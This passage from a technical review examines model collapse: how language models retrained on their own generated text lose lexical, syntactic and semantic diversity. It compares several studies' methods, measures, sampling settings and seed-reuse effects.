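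Sampling alone can produce such a gap. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compares text generated by OLMo with the model's public training data. Distinct-2 was 0.709 in the training data, 0.572 with pure sampling, 0.534 with nucleus sampling and 0.323 with greedy decoding. Guo and colleagues sampled stories at a temperature of 0.7 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, so a sizeable loss in the first generation is unsurprising.

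Syntactic diversity in stories followed a different course, falling by 13% between the human text and generation 1 and then by a further 54% over the five rounds of retraining. This is the experiment's clearest sign of damage building up from one generation to the next, and under restart that damage can only have passed through the text.

Summaries and abstracts show a less regular pattern. In summaries, syntactic diversity dropped by almost half before any synthetic training, recovered slightly, and then halved between generations 5 and 6. The published table gives single values without margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether that last drop is typical.

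Syntactic diversity in abstracts rose at first, exceeding the human score of 4.52 in generations 3 and 4, then fell to 4.10. This was still above generation 1's 3.80, so abstracts had no net loss of syntactic diversity over the five rounds of synthetic training. Guo and colleagues suggest that human abstracts use a narrower range of structures than OPT-350M's pre-training text, which would leave the model room to exceed them. They attribute the later decline partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. This explanation is limited because training restarts in each generation, so forgetting would have to start again each time.

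Which task loses the most diversity depends on the measure, so their scores only partly support their further conclusion that diversity declines most in the freest task, story writing. Between the human text and generation 6, the type-token ratio fell by 73% in stories, compared with 50% in summaries and 45% in abstracts. But abstracts lost a larger share of their distinct-3 and semantic diversity than stories did, and summaries lost a larger share of their syntactic diversity. Retraining itself reduced distinct-3 by only 13% in stories, compared with 28% in summaries and 39% in abstracts, and it cut syntactic diversity by about half in both stories and summaries.

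The sampling settings complicate any comparison between tasks. Abstracts used a temperature of 0.5 and a nucleus threshold of 0.5, while summaries used 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, the model always picks the most likely token when that token's probability is above 10%, so sampling comes close to greedy decoding. The faster lexical decline in summaries may reflect this setting more than the task itself. Guo and colleagues argue that the decoding strategy influences diversity but does not determine it, but they did not test this by running one task under several settings.

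### Why the spread of meanings hardly changed

Semantic diversity in summaries was the same in generation 6 as in the human text. In stories it dipped in generation 1, rose again and ended 1.2 points below the human level. It declined fairly steadily only in abstracts, from 40.4 to 37.1. Guo and colleagues infer that training on synthetic text affects the form of a text more than its content. They found that the main semantic problem was coherence. Later texts covered a wide range of meanings, but their sentences fitted together less well.

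The measure would probably stay high even if content narrowed considerably. A score of 43.7 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of only about 0.13, so most pairs of sentences in human stories are almost unrelated. This is expected, because a random pair usually comes from two stories with different prompts. The prompts are human-written and stay the same in every generation, so a model that always wrote the same story about dragons and the same story about divorce would still produce sentences that differ widely in meaning.

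Guo, Shang and Clavel distinguish this diversity across prompts from diversity among several answers to one prompt, and measure only the first. Neither of their studies therefore shows whether repeated answers to the same question become more alike. This matters more for factual drift, because competing claims about a subject disappear from the answers to a single prompt.

An example from the abstract task shows how claims can change without much effect on diversity scores. The prompt introduces a translation system for a 2020 competition. The human abstract reports work on translation between Chinese and Japanese in both directions. Generation 1 names three different language pairs, all involving English. Generation 3 lists German and French among its pairs, and generation 5 adds Japanese to Czech. The prompt does not name the languages, so even generation 1 had to guess, and each later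 generation trained on its predecessor's guesses. The later abstracts also contain a growing number of links to code and websites, exaggerating a common feature of human abstracts in this field.

These problems did not show up in the perplexity scores. Guo and colleagues used perplexity to check that the models had learned their training data and still wrote text good enough to analyse, and they accepted values below 20. For stories, it fell from 14.1 in generation 1 to 2.70 in generation 6. It dropped suddenly when synthetic training began, which suggests that they measured it on model-written text, where a low value does not indicate quality.

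### Fresh human text and a grammar filter

Guo and colleagues repeated the story experiment with two changes that a developer might make. In one variant, they divided 60% of the human data into six equal parts. Each generation trained on one of these parts, which had not been used to train any earlier model, together with synthetic text based on the other 40% of the data. If they used all of that synthetic text, about a fifth of each training set was human-written. The fresh human text reduced the loss of lexical and syntactic diversity only slightly.

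In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the rise in perplexity on human text. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and a model may still predict human writing fairly well while its own writing becomes narrower. The training sets in the mixed variant were also only about half the size of those in the main experiment, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

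In the other variant, Guo and colleagues scored the synthetic texts with a verifier, a language model trained on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable English. They discarded the lowest-scoring 20% in each generation before training, and diversity fell considerably faster. They explain that quality filters tend to keep common, less inventive writing. However, filtering also made the training sets smaller, and no comparison chain discarded 20% at random, so the verifier's criterion may not explain the entire difference.

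A later experiment supports the idea that the criterion for selecting documents matters. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for six generations and kept half of the synthetic documents each time. Choosing the documents with the least repeated phrasing left 42% more distinct three-word sequences at the end than choosing the same number at random.

### How far the results carry over

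OPT-350M is very small by present standards, and size affects diversity even in models that are not retrained on their own text. When Guo, Shang and Clavel compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, lexical diversity rose with size, semantic diversity stayed level, and syntactic diversity peaked at 7 billion. These differences exist before any such retraining, so they do not show whether larger models lose diversity more slowly during it.

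The same benchmark also measured how much the ranges of human and model sentence structures overlap. For stories, over 99% of the dependency trees in model-written text fell within the human range, but only 35% to 75% of human trees fell within a given model's range. The models wrote normal sentences but left out many structures that people use. An average distance combines both results into one number, so a falling score could mean either fewer human structures or fewer errors.

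Guo and colleagues tested only English, and their measures depend on parsers and embedding models that work less well for languages with few resources. Word counts are easier to extend to other languages. Srivastava trained models on their own text in German, Spanish and Hindi, sampling with a nucleus threshold of 0.8. After nine generations, samples of 13,000 words contained 90% to 92% fewer distinct words, similar to the 89% loss in English. Vocabulary loss under such sampling is therefore not limited to English, but there is no comparable evidence here for syntax.

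### Networks of words and newer measures of meaning

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, in *Characterizing Model Collapse in Large Language Models*, tried to measure content through semantic networks. In such a network, each noun or verb in a document is a node, and a line connects two nodes if the words occur in the same sentence. They counted the nodes, the lines and the connected components, which are groups of nodes with no line to any other group. They also computed the density:

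density = number of lines / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of nodes, and the denominator is the number of lines that could exist.

Gambetta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, for ten generations. In each generation, the model continued 1,000 documents from Wikipedia, BBC news or scientific abstracts. Each text began with 64 human-written tokens, which stayed in the training text, and the model added up to 64 more. Over the generations, the networks lost nodes, lines and components and became denser in all three collections. Gambetta and colleagues interpret this as a loss of semantic diversity, with fewer concepts that occur together more often.

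The invented texts show a weakness in that interpretation. Text A has 7 nodes, 9 lines and a density of 0.43, and the shared verb "destroyed" joins all the nodes into one component. Text B has 8 nodes, 7 lines, a density of 0.25 and three components. Text B reports only one event, but it is more diverse by these measures because "cellar" and "basement" count as separate concepts. The networks therefore measure the variety and arrangement of content words more than the variety of meanings.

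Severe repetition does show up in a continuation's network. One prompt describes a medieval church in the Bulgarian city of Kyustendil. The original model adds that the church stands on the eastern side of the city, that it became a national monument in 2011, and that it has a single nave. By generation 5, the continuation mostly repeats the words "The church is a" and no longer makes any claims about the building. Its network has two nodes, "church" and "is".

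The study's use of greedy decoding probably contributed to this repetition. Gambetta and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Learning by Surprise*, dropped the networks and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They measured normalised entropy, which is highest when a document uses all its words equally often:

H = −Σ q(w) log q(w) / log V

Here q(w) is the share of word w in the document and V is the number of different words. Over ten generations, H fell by 4.7% for abstracts, 8.7% for Wikipedia articles and about 7.5% for all the collections combined. It did not fall when the model was repeatedly fine-tuned on human text. That control matters under continuation because repeated training alone could narrow a model's language.

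The modest size of these declines may be misleading, because H can miss the repetition of a whole phrase. Dividing by log V removes the effect of vocabulary size, so H measures only how evenly a passage uses its words. A passage that repeats "The church is a" and nothing else has an H of 1, the maximum, because its four words are equally common.

The revised study also tested whether the model could still tell which of four endings to a short passage made sense. Accuracy fell by about 23% of its initial value when the model trained on the combined collections, but by only 1.7% when it trained on abstracts. Varied wording does not guarantee that this ability survives. In Mitchell's experiment, accuracy on the same test fell from 73% to about 65% over six generations, whether or not a filter had preserved the vocabulary.

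## Which words and sentence structures spread and which disappear

Two studies from May 2026 counted individual features of the text from one generation to the next. Unlike average diversity scores, these counts show which words and structures a retrained model uses more often and which it drops. Both studies found that irregular verb forms became less common relative to regular ones. But one study attributes the losses mainly to grammatical complexity and the other mainly to rarity, and they disagree even about an ordinary structure like the passive.

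### Seventeen features in five small models

*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) retrained five models on their own text: GPT-2 with 124 million weights, OPT with 1.3 billion, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, with up to 2.8 billion. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, each starting with one of 32 statement openings, and then trained on them for one pass. Training continued from the previous round's model, with the new texts replacing the old ones, and used no human text. Generation 0 was the released model, so generation 10 had been retrained ten times.

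Liu chose 17 features before seeing any results and counted how often each occurred per token. The table shows how far 13 of them had moved from their starting level in GPT-2.

| Feature | Depth | By gen. 4 | By gen. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | 0 | +115% | +126% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "possibly") | 0 | +59% | +44% |
| Em-dashes | 0 | +30% | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −97% | −99% |
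| Regular past tense ("walked") | 1 | +53% | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −72% | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −95% | −92% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −64% | −57% |
| Passives | 2 | −67% | −56% |
| Irregular past tense ("wrote") | 2 | −46% | −52% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −34% | −28% |
| Adverbial clauses ("when it rained") | 2 | +8% | +2% |
| Subjunctives ("if it were open") | 3 | −66% | −53% |

The second column gives each feature's structural depth, Liu's term for the smallest number of nested grammatical links a sentence needs to contain that feature. A writer can add "however" to almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. A passive needs a form of "be", a participle and a rearrangement of the subject and object, so Liu gives it a depth of 2. The structural-depth hypothesis is that deeper features decline faster.

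The proposed reason deep structures decline is that a model writes one token at a time and can make a mistake at each link. If it gets each link right with probability p, it completes a structure of depth d with probability p^d. This alone explains only why deep structures are rare. They decline if each model also writes them less often than they appear in its training text. If, for example, each link reduces a structure's frequency by 5% per generation, then after ten generations about 60% of the structures with one link remain, 36% of those with two and 21% of those with three.

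Liu also argues that some features spread because they appear only when sampling is varied, which makes them over-represented in the training text, and they then reinforce themselves. GPT-2 wrote 1.60 discourse markers per 1,000 tokens with nucleus sampling but only 0.08 with greedy decoding, and discourse markers spread. It wrote 5.56 passives per 1,000 tokens with nucleus sampling and 13.24 with greedy decoding, and passives declined. A simple drift towards the most probable text would predict fewer discourse markers and more passives.

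### Where depth predicts well and where it fails

Across the five models, the rank correlation with a feature's rate of decline was 0.54 for its depth and 0.225 for its initial frequency. The 85 data points behind these correlations are the same 17 features measured in each of five models, so they are not independent. When Liu averaged each feature over the models, the correlations were 0.66 for depth and 0.08 for frequency. A test of whether depth predicts decline better than frequency narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059).

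The GPT-2 results are the most detailed, but they are weak evidence for a correlation with depth. The correlation across 17 features is 0.373, which could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Three shorter runs with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.18 after six generations, whereas the main run had reached 0.42 by then. Random seeds can greatly affect these retraining loops. *Break Step* (2026) found that seven models quickly lost lexical diversity when every generation reused the same random numbers. Their diversity score fell below 0.4 by the third generation, but stayed at 0.98 or above when each generation used new random numbers.

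As a control, Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of generations. The correlation with depth was then 0.039. The comparable self-training figure is GPT-2's 0.373, not the pooled 0.54, because the control used only GPT-2. The slopes reported for human text imply that no feature fell by more than about 20% over ten generations, so the large losses of questions and passives come from self-training. The same slopes allow a rise of almost 60%, which is more than hedges or em-dashes rose in the self-training run. The control therefore provides less support for the claim that self-training spreads surface markers.

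Exclamation marks had the lowest possible depth and the largest loss. Liu attributes this loss to their low starting rate, 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, which was too low for the reinforcement to begin. Hedges started at 1.16 and rose by 44%, so the threshold would have to lie in the narrow gap between the two rates. A simpler explanation is that all 32 prompts begin a statement and the text moved towards essay-like prose, where exclamation marks and questions are rare. Liu accepts that this shift in genre may have enlarged some losses. Excluding exclamation and question marks raises the pooled correlation with depth slightly, to 0.57, so they are not the source of the correlation.

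The timing does not fit the hypothesis well either. A constant loss per link would continue in every generation, but most of the decline happened by generation 4. Passives then recovered from 33% to 45% of their starting level, and subjunctives from 34% to 47%.

In the larger models, the deep structures as a group often did not disappear at all. The table gives the average change by generation 10 at each depth.

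| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia (410 million) | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

The 131% average comes mostly from parentheses, which rose by 723% when that model began writing in the style of an internet forum. Without them the average is 12%. The largest model has the strongest correlation between depth and decline, 0.705, because its surface markers multiplied while its deeper structures stayed about level. The correlation depends only on how features changed relative to one another, so it can be high even when few of them decline. Depth 3 contains only one feature, the subjunctive, so the results for that depth are uncertain.

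### Connectives, hedges and em-dashes

Researchers use discourse markers, hedges and em-dashes, among other features, to recognise machine-written text. Liu suggests that these features have become typical of such text because they survive and spread when models learn from model output. The five models in the experiment were trained only to predict text, not to act as chat assistants, so the results do not show where the style of today's assistants comes from.

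The spread of these markers also seems to depend on the sampling method. Liu repeated the GPT-2 loop for five generations at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. The averages for features of depth 0 and depth 1 each fell by about 11%, while the average for depth 2 fell by 26.5%. With a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus threshold of 0.9, nearly every feature declined. Deep structures thus still declined more than shallow ones under pure sampling, but surface markers no longer increased.

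The repetition penalty of 1.1 in Liu's main experiment may have contributed to that rise. The penalty lowers the scores of tokens that already occur in the text, which favors alternating between "however", "moreover" and "nevertheless" and discourages a second question mark. In Srivastava's loop with a small Qwen model, the share of the most common word fell by about two thirds over nine generations with the same penalty and rose by about 14% without it, although vocabulary shrank in both cases. Nobody has run Liu's main experiment without the penalty, so its effect on connectives remains a conjecture.

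A rise in hedging could also change what a text claims, because "perhaps a master mason built the tower" is a weaker claim than "a master mason built the tower". However, GPT-2's initial rate was only about one hedge per 860 tokens, so the 44% increase would add roughly one hedge per 2,000 tokens.

### Why text can look more complex while losing structures

By common measures, GPT-2's text became richer over the ten generations. The type-token ratio in 100-word windows rose from 0.89 to 0.98, average word length from 4.9 to 6.2 letters, and the average depth of the dependency trees from 3.8 to 5.6. Liu calls this the superficial complexity paradox.

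The type-token ratio does not measure sentence structure, and the repetition penalty raises the ratio. Srivastava's GPT-2, which had no penalty, started at only 0.75.

A dependency tree can become deeper without gaining a clause. In "the cost of repairs to the roof of the church in the village", each noun after "cost" depends on an earlier one, so every new phrase adds a level even though the expression has no verb. Liu attributes the deeper trees to similar long chains and to clauses that the model strings together instead of nesting.

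Liu's own figures, however, suggest that nesting did not disappear. The number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by 33%, from 1.86 to 2.48. Relative clauses fell by 28%, but Liu counted them per token, so the two results are compatible if sentences grew longer. For example, 20-word sentences with an average of two subordinate clauses have 100 of them per 1,000 words, while 40-word sentences with an average of 2.7 have only about 67. Liu also prints a sentence from generation 10 and describes it as having no subordination beyond one clause with "while", but it contains other subordinate clauses, including ones that begin "some argue that" and "how quickly humans can adapt". The losses of passives and questions in GPT-2 are clear, but the evidence doesn't support the broader claim that its clause structure died.

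### Compositionality rises and then falls

The second study used larger models. Guo, Wu and Yiu, a different team from Guo, Shang and colleagues, ran LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations with restart and replacement. Each generation produced 50,000 continuations at a temperature of 0.8 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95, and the next trained on them for three passes. The team repeated each condition with five random seeds.

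Their predictions come from research on iterated learning. Smith, Kirby and colleagues had already linked this research to model collapse in a 2024 letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*. In laboratory experiments with people, a language that only has to be easy to learn tends to lose distinctions until one word stands for many things. If speakers also have to make themselves understood, the language keeps those distinctions and expresses them systematically.

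This kind of systematic expression is called compositionality: the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. "Anna sent a letter to Paul" and "The museum lent a painting to the school" describe similar events, a giver passing a thing to a receiver, and express them in the same grammatical pattern. Guo, Wu and Yiu measured how consistently a text does this in three steps:

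1. For every pair of sentences, they computed a distance in meaning from the overlap of roles such as giver, thing and receiver.
2. They computed a distance in form from the number of edits that turn one sentence's dependency pattern into the other's.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose three pairs rank first, second and third by distance in meaning. If they rank in the same order by distance in form, the score is 1. If the last two swap places in the ranking by form, the score is 0.5.

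In LLaMA-2 without a filter, the compositionality score rose from 0.41 in the human seed text to 0.47 in generation 3, then fell to 0.31 in generation 10. Mistral's score also peaked in generation 3, at 0.48. Human text from three other collections averaged 0.43. In a separate test, which asked the models to translate unfamiliar sentences into logical formulas, accuracy similarly rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%.

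The score could also rise simply because a text that loses both meanings and forms can look more systematic. Guo, Wu and Yiu checked for this by measuring how many independent directions the meanings vary in. That number fell only from 12.4 to 12.1 during the first three generations, then dropped to 7.2 by generation 10.

Another possible explanation for the early rise in the score is that the first generations only remove irregularities from human text. The researchers tested this with a second seed collection, generated from a formal grammar with regular verbs and fixed sentence patterns. If that explanation were right, the score for this collection should have fallen from the start. Instead it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 in generation 3 before falling to 0.33.

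This control is weaker than the main result because its rise is only 0.02. The starting score of 0.52 was also well below 1, so the text could still have become more regular by this measure. Every generation also restarted from a base model trained on ordinary human text, which could bring irregular patterns back into the chain. The later decline is much larger and appears with both seeds and both models.

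### Filtering for text that a reader can use

If a language stays systematic only when someone has to understand it, filtering for usable text should slow the decline. Guo, Wu and Yiu compared keeping every text, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% scored highest by a verifier, the larger model LLaMA-2-13B. The verifier scored whether it could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent with itself, and whether a summary preserved its content. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 in generation 10.

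| Measure | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Task-based 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Variety of constructions, in bits | not given | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

The random filter made almost no difference, so the benefit of the task-based filter comes from how it selects text, not from the smaller training set. But the grammar filter of Guo, Shang and colleagues made diversity fall faster. The three tasks probably favour passages with specific, recoverable content over common phrasing. This could explain the opposite results, though no one has compared the two filters in the same retraining loop.

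The verifier was a different and larger model than the writer, so it also brought outside information into the loop. Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, produced a similar score of 0.47 even though it is smaller than the writer. The benefit therefore does not require a larger verifier, but it may still require a separate one. None of the three tasks tests whether a passage is true, so a clear and consistent passage that names the wrong architect would pass all of them.

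### What the Zipf exponent measures

Guo, Wu and Yiu also report that the distribution of words became narrower, and cite the Zipf exponent as evidence. Zipf's law describes how word frequency depends on rank:

frequency of the word at rank r ∝ r^(−α)

When the Zipf exponent α is 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. In LLaMA-2's text, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82, and the number of different words halved from 28,412 to 14,209.

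The smaller vocabulary is direct evidence of loss, but a lower exponent normally means that a text uses its words more evenly. If both fitted curves held exactly, the share of the most common word would fall from about 12.7% to 3.8%, and the chance that two randomly drawn words match would fall from about 2.5% to 0.3%. Srivastava's experiment with GPT-2 showed that a text can lose rare words and still use the remaining ones more evenly, so calling both changes "narrowing" hides the difference between them.

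Their temperature results make the exponent harder to interpret. If a temperature below 1 acted directly on the word frequencies, it would divide α by T in each generation, raising it from 1.07 to 1.34 in one step at 0.8. Yet they report the lowest exponent, 0.74, at the lowest temperature, 0.5. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on text sampled at 0.7, the share of the most common word grew by about half over nine generations. The discrepancy may arise because frequencies in large collections fall more steeply among rare words than among common ones, so removing the rare words would leave a flatter curve to fit. In that case, the falling exponent would be a side effect of losing rare words, and the vocabulary count would be the better measure.

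### Regular verbs and rare constructions

The share of regular forms among 200 English verbs rose steadily in LLaMA-2's unfiltered text. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that regular forms replaced rare irregular ones first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" lasted until generation 10. German and Turkish also became more regular. Liu attributes the rise of regular past tenses and the fall of irregular ones to depth, on the grounds that irregular verbs cluster in embedded clauses, but a preference for regular endings would produce the same result regardless of depth. Forms such as "goed" are surprising in a model that restarts each generation from weights trained on ordinary English, and the finding needs replication.

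Guo, Wu and Yiu also tracked 50 sentence constructions and divided them into four groups by frequency. By generation 10, the rarest group retained 32% of its original variety and the most common group 88%. Inverted quotations such as "said the mason" disappeared first, followed by rhetorical questions. Clefts ("it was the mason who built it") lasted until generation 4, and simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted through all ten generations. The correlation between a construction's frequency and how long it survived was 0.73.

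Rare words can also disappear. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained a model that writes one character at a time and found that its coverage of rare words fell to 4% of the starting value by generation 6. Much of the loss came in the first generation, because the model misspelled most rare words. It had few chances to learn each word's spelling and had to get every letter right to preserve the word.

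### Rarity against depth

The two studies seem to give opposite answers about frequency, but they differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Liu | Guo, Wu and Yiu |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.1 to 2.8 billion weights | 7 billion |
| Weight rule | continuation | restart |
| Point of comparison | the first model's text | human text |
| Features | 17, many of them punctuation | 50 constructions |
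| Frequency, as used in the correlation | occurrences per token | type frequency |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9, with a repetition penalty | 0.8 |

The two correlations use different kinds of frequency. In the study of constructions, type frequency normally means the number of different words that can fill a pattern. The passive works with thousands of verbs, so it has a high type frequency even in a text that seldom uses it. Liu instead counted occurrences. A feature could therefore rank high in one study and low in the other.

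Liu also presents the weak correlation with frequency as evidence against the standard account of model collapse, in which sampling misses rare items, but the features in that experiment were too common to test this account. Even the subjunctive, the rarest feature for which Liu reports a rate, occurred about 0.24 times per 1,000 tokens, or about 180 times in the 768,000 tokens of one generation. If occurrences were independent, chance would typically shift its frequency by about 23% over ten generations, but it had fallen by 62% after two. Chance would typically shift the frequency of exclamation marks by 11%, but they almost vanished. Chance alone cannot explain such losses, so something must have systematically reduced the frequency of these features.

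Sampling at a temperature below 1 is a more likely cause of the loss of rare constructions than chance omission, because it makes the less probable choice at each point even less likely. The seed text of Guo, Wu and Yiu had around ten million tokens, so a construction that occurred only once in 10,000 tokens would still appear about a thousand times. In their tests, the variety of constructions in generation 10 was 3.52 bits at a temperature of 1.0, 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. A rare construction usually has a more common alternative, such as "the mason built it" for the cleft "it was the mason who built it". A deep construction may require several less probable choices in a row. Frequency and depth could therefore both be indirect measures of how improbable a structure is where it might occur, which neither study measured.

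Neither analysis completely separates the effects of frequency and depth. Liu adjusted for frequency and found that depth still predicted decline, with a correlation of 0.49. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not adjust for depth, and their rare constructions, such as clefts and rhetorical questions, also tend to depend on context. They name fewer than half of the 50 constructions, so readers cannot assign depths to the rest and check for this effect.

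The studies disagree most clearly about the passive. Liu's GPT-2 had lost half of its passives by generation 2, and Pythia-1.4B lost half by generation 10. Guo, Wu and Yiu rank the passive among their five most durable constructions, surviving until generation 9. The difference may come from whether each generation restarts from the base model or continues from the previous generation's weights. Under restart, a base model that learned passives from human text can reintroduce them in every generation, whereas under continuation a small bias against them builds up in the weights. Measurement may also matter. Liu's search pattern matches only regular participles, so it detects "was destroyed" but misses "was built", and it finds about 31% of all passives. Guo, Wu and Yiu's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their two named examples of morphological constructions, the passive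 and the comparative, survived until generations 9 and 8, but the average they report for that group is 6.1. Counting passives with one method in the same model, under both restart and continuation, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

If retraining makes passive sentences rarer, factual content could change too. "The tower was built in 1420" leaves out the builder. A model that rarely produces the passive has to name someone or reword the sentence, and if it has not learned who built the tower, it may generate a false name. No experiment has tested whether this happens in a self-training loop.

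A structure can also disappear from the text even if the model can still produce it. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reviews evidence that even fairly small models learn the form of rare constructions such as "let alone", though they often fail to learn their meaning. Both retraining studies counted constructions in text the models wrote from ordinary openings. Neither asked a late-generation model to turn an active sentence into a passive or a statement into a question, which would have shown whether it could no longer produce these structures or had only stopped using them.

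## What makes the loss of diversity faster or slower

Some self-training loops fill with repeated phrases within three generations, while others keep nearly all their variety for five or more. The speed depends partly on the model, but also on how the software draws random numbers, how much human text each generation receives, what kind of text starts the loop, and how many models share it.

### How a reused random seed causes fast loss

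Sampling software produces random numbers from a seed, a starting value that always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so others can repeat an experiment. *Break Step* showed that fixing the seed can make a self-training loop collapse within three generations.

Its experiments used eight base models with 1 to 4 billion weights, under restart and replacement. In each generation, a model continued the openings of 4,200 Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on 2,100 of the continuations. The fast loss arises from the way vLLM, a program for running language models, picks each token:

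1. For every token in the vocabulary, vLLM draws a random positive number that averages 1.
2. It divides each token's probability by that token's number and picks the token with the largest result, so a small number is an advantage. Over many independent draws, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.
3. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same numbers at the same position. A token with a very small number then wins at that position in many unrelated texts.
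4. The next model trains on these texts and learns to give the winning tokens a higher probability.
5. If the next generation reuses the seed, the same tokens get the same small numbers at the same positions, and they now win in even more texts.

In the first batch from StableLM-2-1.6B, before any retraining, the word "in" appeared at one position in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about 5 at a typical position. *Break Step* gives an approximate formula for this effect. A token with probability p and random number x wins in a share of the texts equal to

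exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose a token has probability p = 5% and random number x = 0.05. It then wins in 39% of the texts. If training moves its probability halfway towards that share, p rises to 22%, and with the same x the token wins in 84% of the next generation's texts. One generation later it wins in 96%. If each generation drew new random numbers instead, they would favour the same token again only by luck. With a typical value of 0.69, the token would win in only 8% of the second generation's texts, well below its new probability of 22%.

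The experiments tested sharing a seed within a batch separately from reusing it in later generations. The table shows the number of distinct four-word sequences divided by the total number of four-word sequences in 800 texts.

| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B, start | Gen. 3 | StableLM-3B, start | Gen. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per batch, reused every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 | 0.983 | 0.051 |
| One per batch, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
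| One per text, reused every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| One per text, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Fast loss occurred only when the texts shared a seed and the next generation reused it. In the StableLM-2-1.6B chain in the first row, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at the start, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. Using a new shared seed in every generation slowed the spread of such phrases but did not always prevent it. In Minitron-4B, one phrase still reached 30% of the texts by generation 8.

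Models also learn the repetition from their training text. When the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model generated each text with a separate seed, its score recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but a phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of the new ones. In a StableLM-3B chain where only 30% of the texts shared the reused seed, those texts scored 0.37 by generation 3, while the others still scored 0.98. By generation 5, the others had fallen to 0.83, because every model trained on the whole mixture.

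A high score did not guarantee readable text. Three of the eight models became incoherent even with a separate seed for each text. By generation 3, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B contained long runs of symbols, yet its score was 0.996 because random nonsense rarely repeats a four-word sequence. Two Qwen models drifted into lists of words and switched between languages, with scores of 0.98 and 0.99. The change was visible in the perplexity of the generated texts, measured with GPT-2 Large, which rose to 2.6 and 3.5 times its starting value for the two Qwen models.

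### Which earlier results a reused seed can explain

Beam search and greedy decoding draw no random numbers, so a reused sampling seed cannot explain the repetition in Shumailov and colleagues' chains or in the first version of Gambetta and colleagues' study.

Reusing the seed is also unlikely to explain losses at low temperatures. *Break Step* repeated the comparison at a temperature of 0.7 with both StableLM models, and reusing the seed made no noticeable difference over six generations. Guo, Shang and colleagues sampled at 0.3 to 0.7, and Gambetta and colleagues sampled at 0.6 in their revised study. The low temperature is a more likely cause of their losses. With separate seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.99 to 0.92 over six generations at a temperature of 0.7, but stayed at 0.999 for five generations at a temperature of 1, which agrees with the earlier calculation for low temperatures.

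Srivastava's GPT-2 runs with pure sampling do not fit the pattern either. They lost rare words but kept nearly all their variety in short phrases, whereas reusing a seed fills the texts with identical phrases.

Liu's experiments, at a temperature of 0.9, and those of Guo, Wu and Yiu, at 0.8, are harder to judge because their temperatures fall between the two that *Break Step* tested. The software also matters. For example, the standard text generator in the Hugging Face library draws separate random numbers for each text in a batch, even with a fixed seed. Researchers would need to report how they set their seeds to rule out seeding as a cause.

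The clearest case is in the data behind *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), a study by Kazdan and colleagues of how synthetic data affects later models. Their program sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time to the language model Gemma-2-27B, with the same random seed. One of the released datasets has 12,531 texts, only 907 of them distinct, and three quarters of its entries are texts that occur 54 to 60 times each. The next model trained on these copies. *Break Step* does not estimate how much the duplication affected the study's conclusions, and it checked no other published program.

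Continuing from the previous generation's weights did not speed up the loss of diversity in the one model tested, StableLM-2-1.6B. With separate seeds, its phrase diversity and perplexity were almost the same under continuation as under restart through generation 5. Neither score measures particular sentence structures, so the result does not explain why passives disappeared early in Liu's experiment and late in Guo, Wu and Yiu's.

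### Separating synthetic text from further training

Comparing a late generation with the starting model mixes the effects of synthetic text and additional training. To separate them, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, ran a second chain alongside each self-training loop. Each model in the loop trained only on its predecessor's output, while each model in the second chain trained on a new portion of a large collection of real text. Both chains started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps on the same amount of text.

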